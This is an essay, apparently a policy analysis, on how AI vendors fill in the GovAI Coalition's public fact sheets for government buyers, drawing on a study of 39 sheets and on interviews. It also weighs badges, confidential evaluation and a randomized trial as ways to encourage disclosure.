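Evidence on vendors comes from the GovAI Coalition, which American state and local governments formed in 2023 to help them buy AI sensibly. The coalition asks vendors to complete a fact sheet of 23 open-ended questions about how their product works, what data it learned from and how well it performs, and it keeps a public, searchable registry of completed sheets. A vendor has to submit a sheet to join the coalition, which has more than 600 public bodies as members, so completing one already rewards vendors with access to customers.

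*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored how much each one disclosed, using a 1-to-3 scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten public officials, for about 20 hours in all.

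Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for and where they might not work, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score for this. Another measure was less favorable, as 22 sheets got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of these sheets mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. No sheet got the top score for performance, which required the vendor to explain how it tested the product, what it found, who did the testing and when it would test again.

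Even the figures that vendors gave were hard to use. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without saying what the test contained. If the vendor had chosen easy questions, 90% could be a poor result. Another vendor answered the performance question by saying its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70% to 90%, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

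Vendors had several reasons to be vague. Many saw the fact sheet as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. They also feared that competitors would get their answers through public records requests. Some could not answer because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. The coalition mostly checks whether a sheet is complete, not whether it is accurate, so vendors rarely face consequences for vague answers.

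Some of this vagueness suits public buyers. One official said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know what problem the product solved. Others wanted details about training data and bias, but officials and vendors acknowledged that public agencies may lack the expertise to interpret them. Agencies therefore often rely on outside certificates for matters such as information security, but no comparable certificate exists for bias or model behavior. Some agencies would probably use a trustworthy AI certificate.

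### Would a badge or a faster contract help?

Kuehnert and colleagues asked vendors and officials about rewards that governments might offer. Their interview guide included certificates or badges, preferred listing in the coalition's marketplace and faster contracts. It also described a scheme in which a better fact sheet would earn a higher badge with better benefits. The published findings do not report the answers, so the study offers no direct evidence on whether vendors want these rewards or which they prefer.

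Other remarks suggest that at least some would. One vendor wanted "any exposure, especially for small companies", which a prominent listing would provide, and said that sharing more with state and local governments had led to better opportunities. Most of the vendors supported stricter evaluation, often because it would set their products apart. Public bodies could strengthen that motive by giving tested products preference in contracts, as South Korean law already does for some kinds of AI.

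But a badge does not remove vendors' fear that rivals will read the fact sheet. A vendor that regards its methods as "our edge" will weigh the badge against the risk of losing that edge. The coalition could reduce this risk by letting an independent evaluator see sensitive details in confidence and publish only the results. The evaluator's files would need to be exempt from public records laws, or vendors would withhold details from it too.

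A badge for a good fact sheet would also reward good writing. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify quality from the sheets alone, but to add methods such as independent audits, pilots and system testing. They still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation. One official described a vendor that gave honest but imperfect answers because it trusted the city not to use them as a "gotcha". If the sheet had decided who got a badge, that vendor might have polished its answers instead.

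These lessons apply only partly to frontier developers. Every vendor in the interviews had 200 employees or fewer, while OpenAI and Google have large legal departments and little need for publicity from a city's registry. But frontier developers could solve one problem for smaller companies by publishing their models' training information and error rates in a standard form, which vendors that build on those models could copy into their own fact sheets. Several interviewees suggested a similar shortcut for commonly used models, because "everyone is using GPT".

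The vendors in the study had also already joined a coalition that asks for disclosure, or were selling to its members. A reward has to persuade companies that have so far refused, and their reasons may be different. In interviews and surveys, a company asked whether it would disclose more in return for faster contracts also has an incentive to say yes, even if it would disclose the same amount without them. If 90% of voters supported a tax credit for testing, the credit might be easier to pass, but that support wouldn't show whether the credit would change what companies do.

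The GovAI Coalition could test whether an incentive increases disclosure, at least among small vendors. It could randomly choose half of its new applicants and offer them a place at the top of the registry if they reported a performance result and explained how they got it. In Kuehnert and colleagues' sample, 18 of 39 vendors (46%) reported any result. If 70% of the vendors with the offer disclosed this information and 46% of the others did, the offer would have raised disclosure by 24 percentage points. Hundreds of vendors have used the fact sheet, and with 100 in each group, a gap that large would rarely be due to chance.
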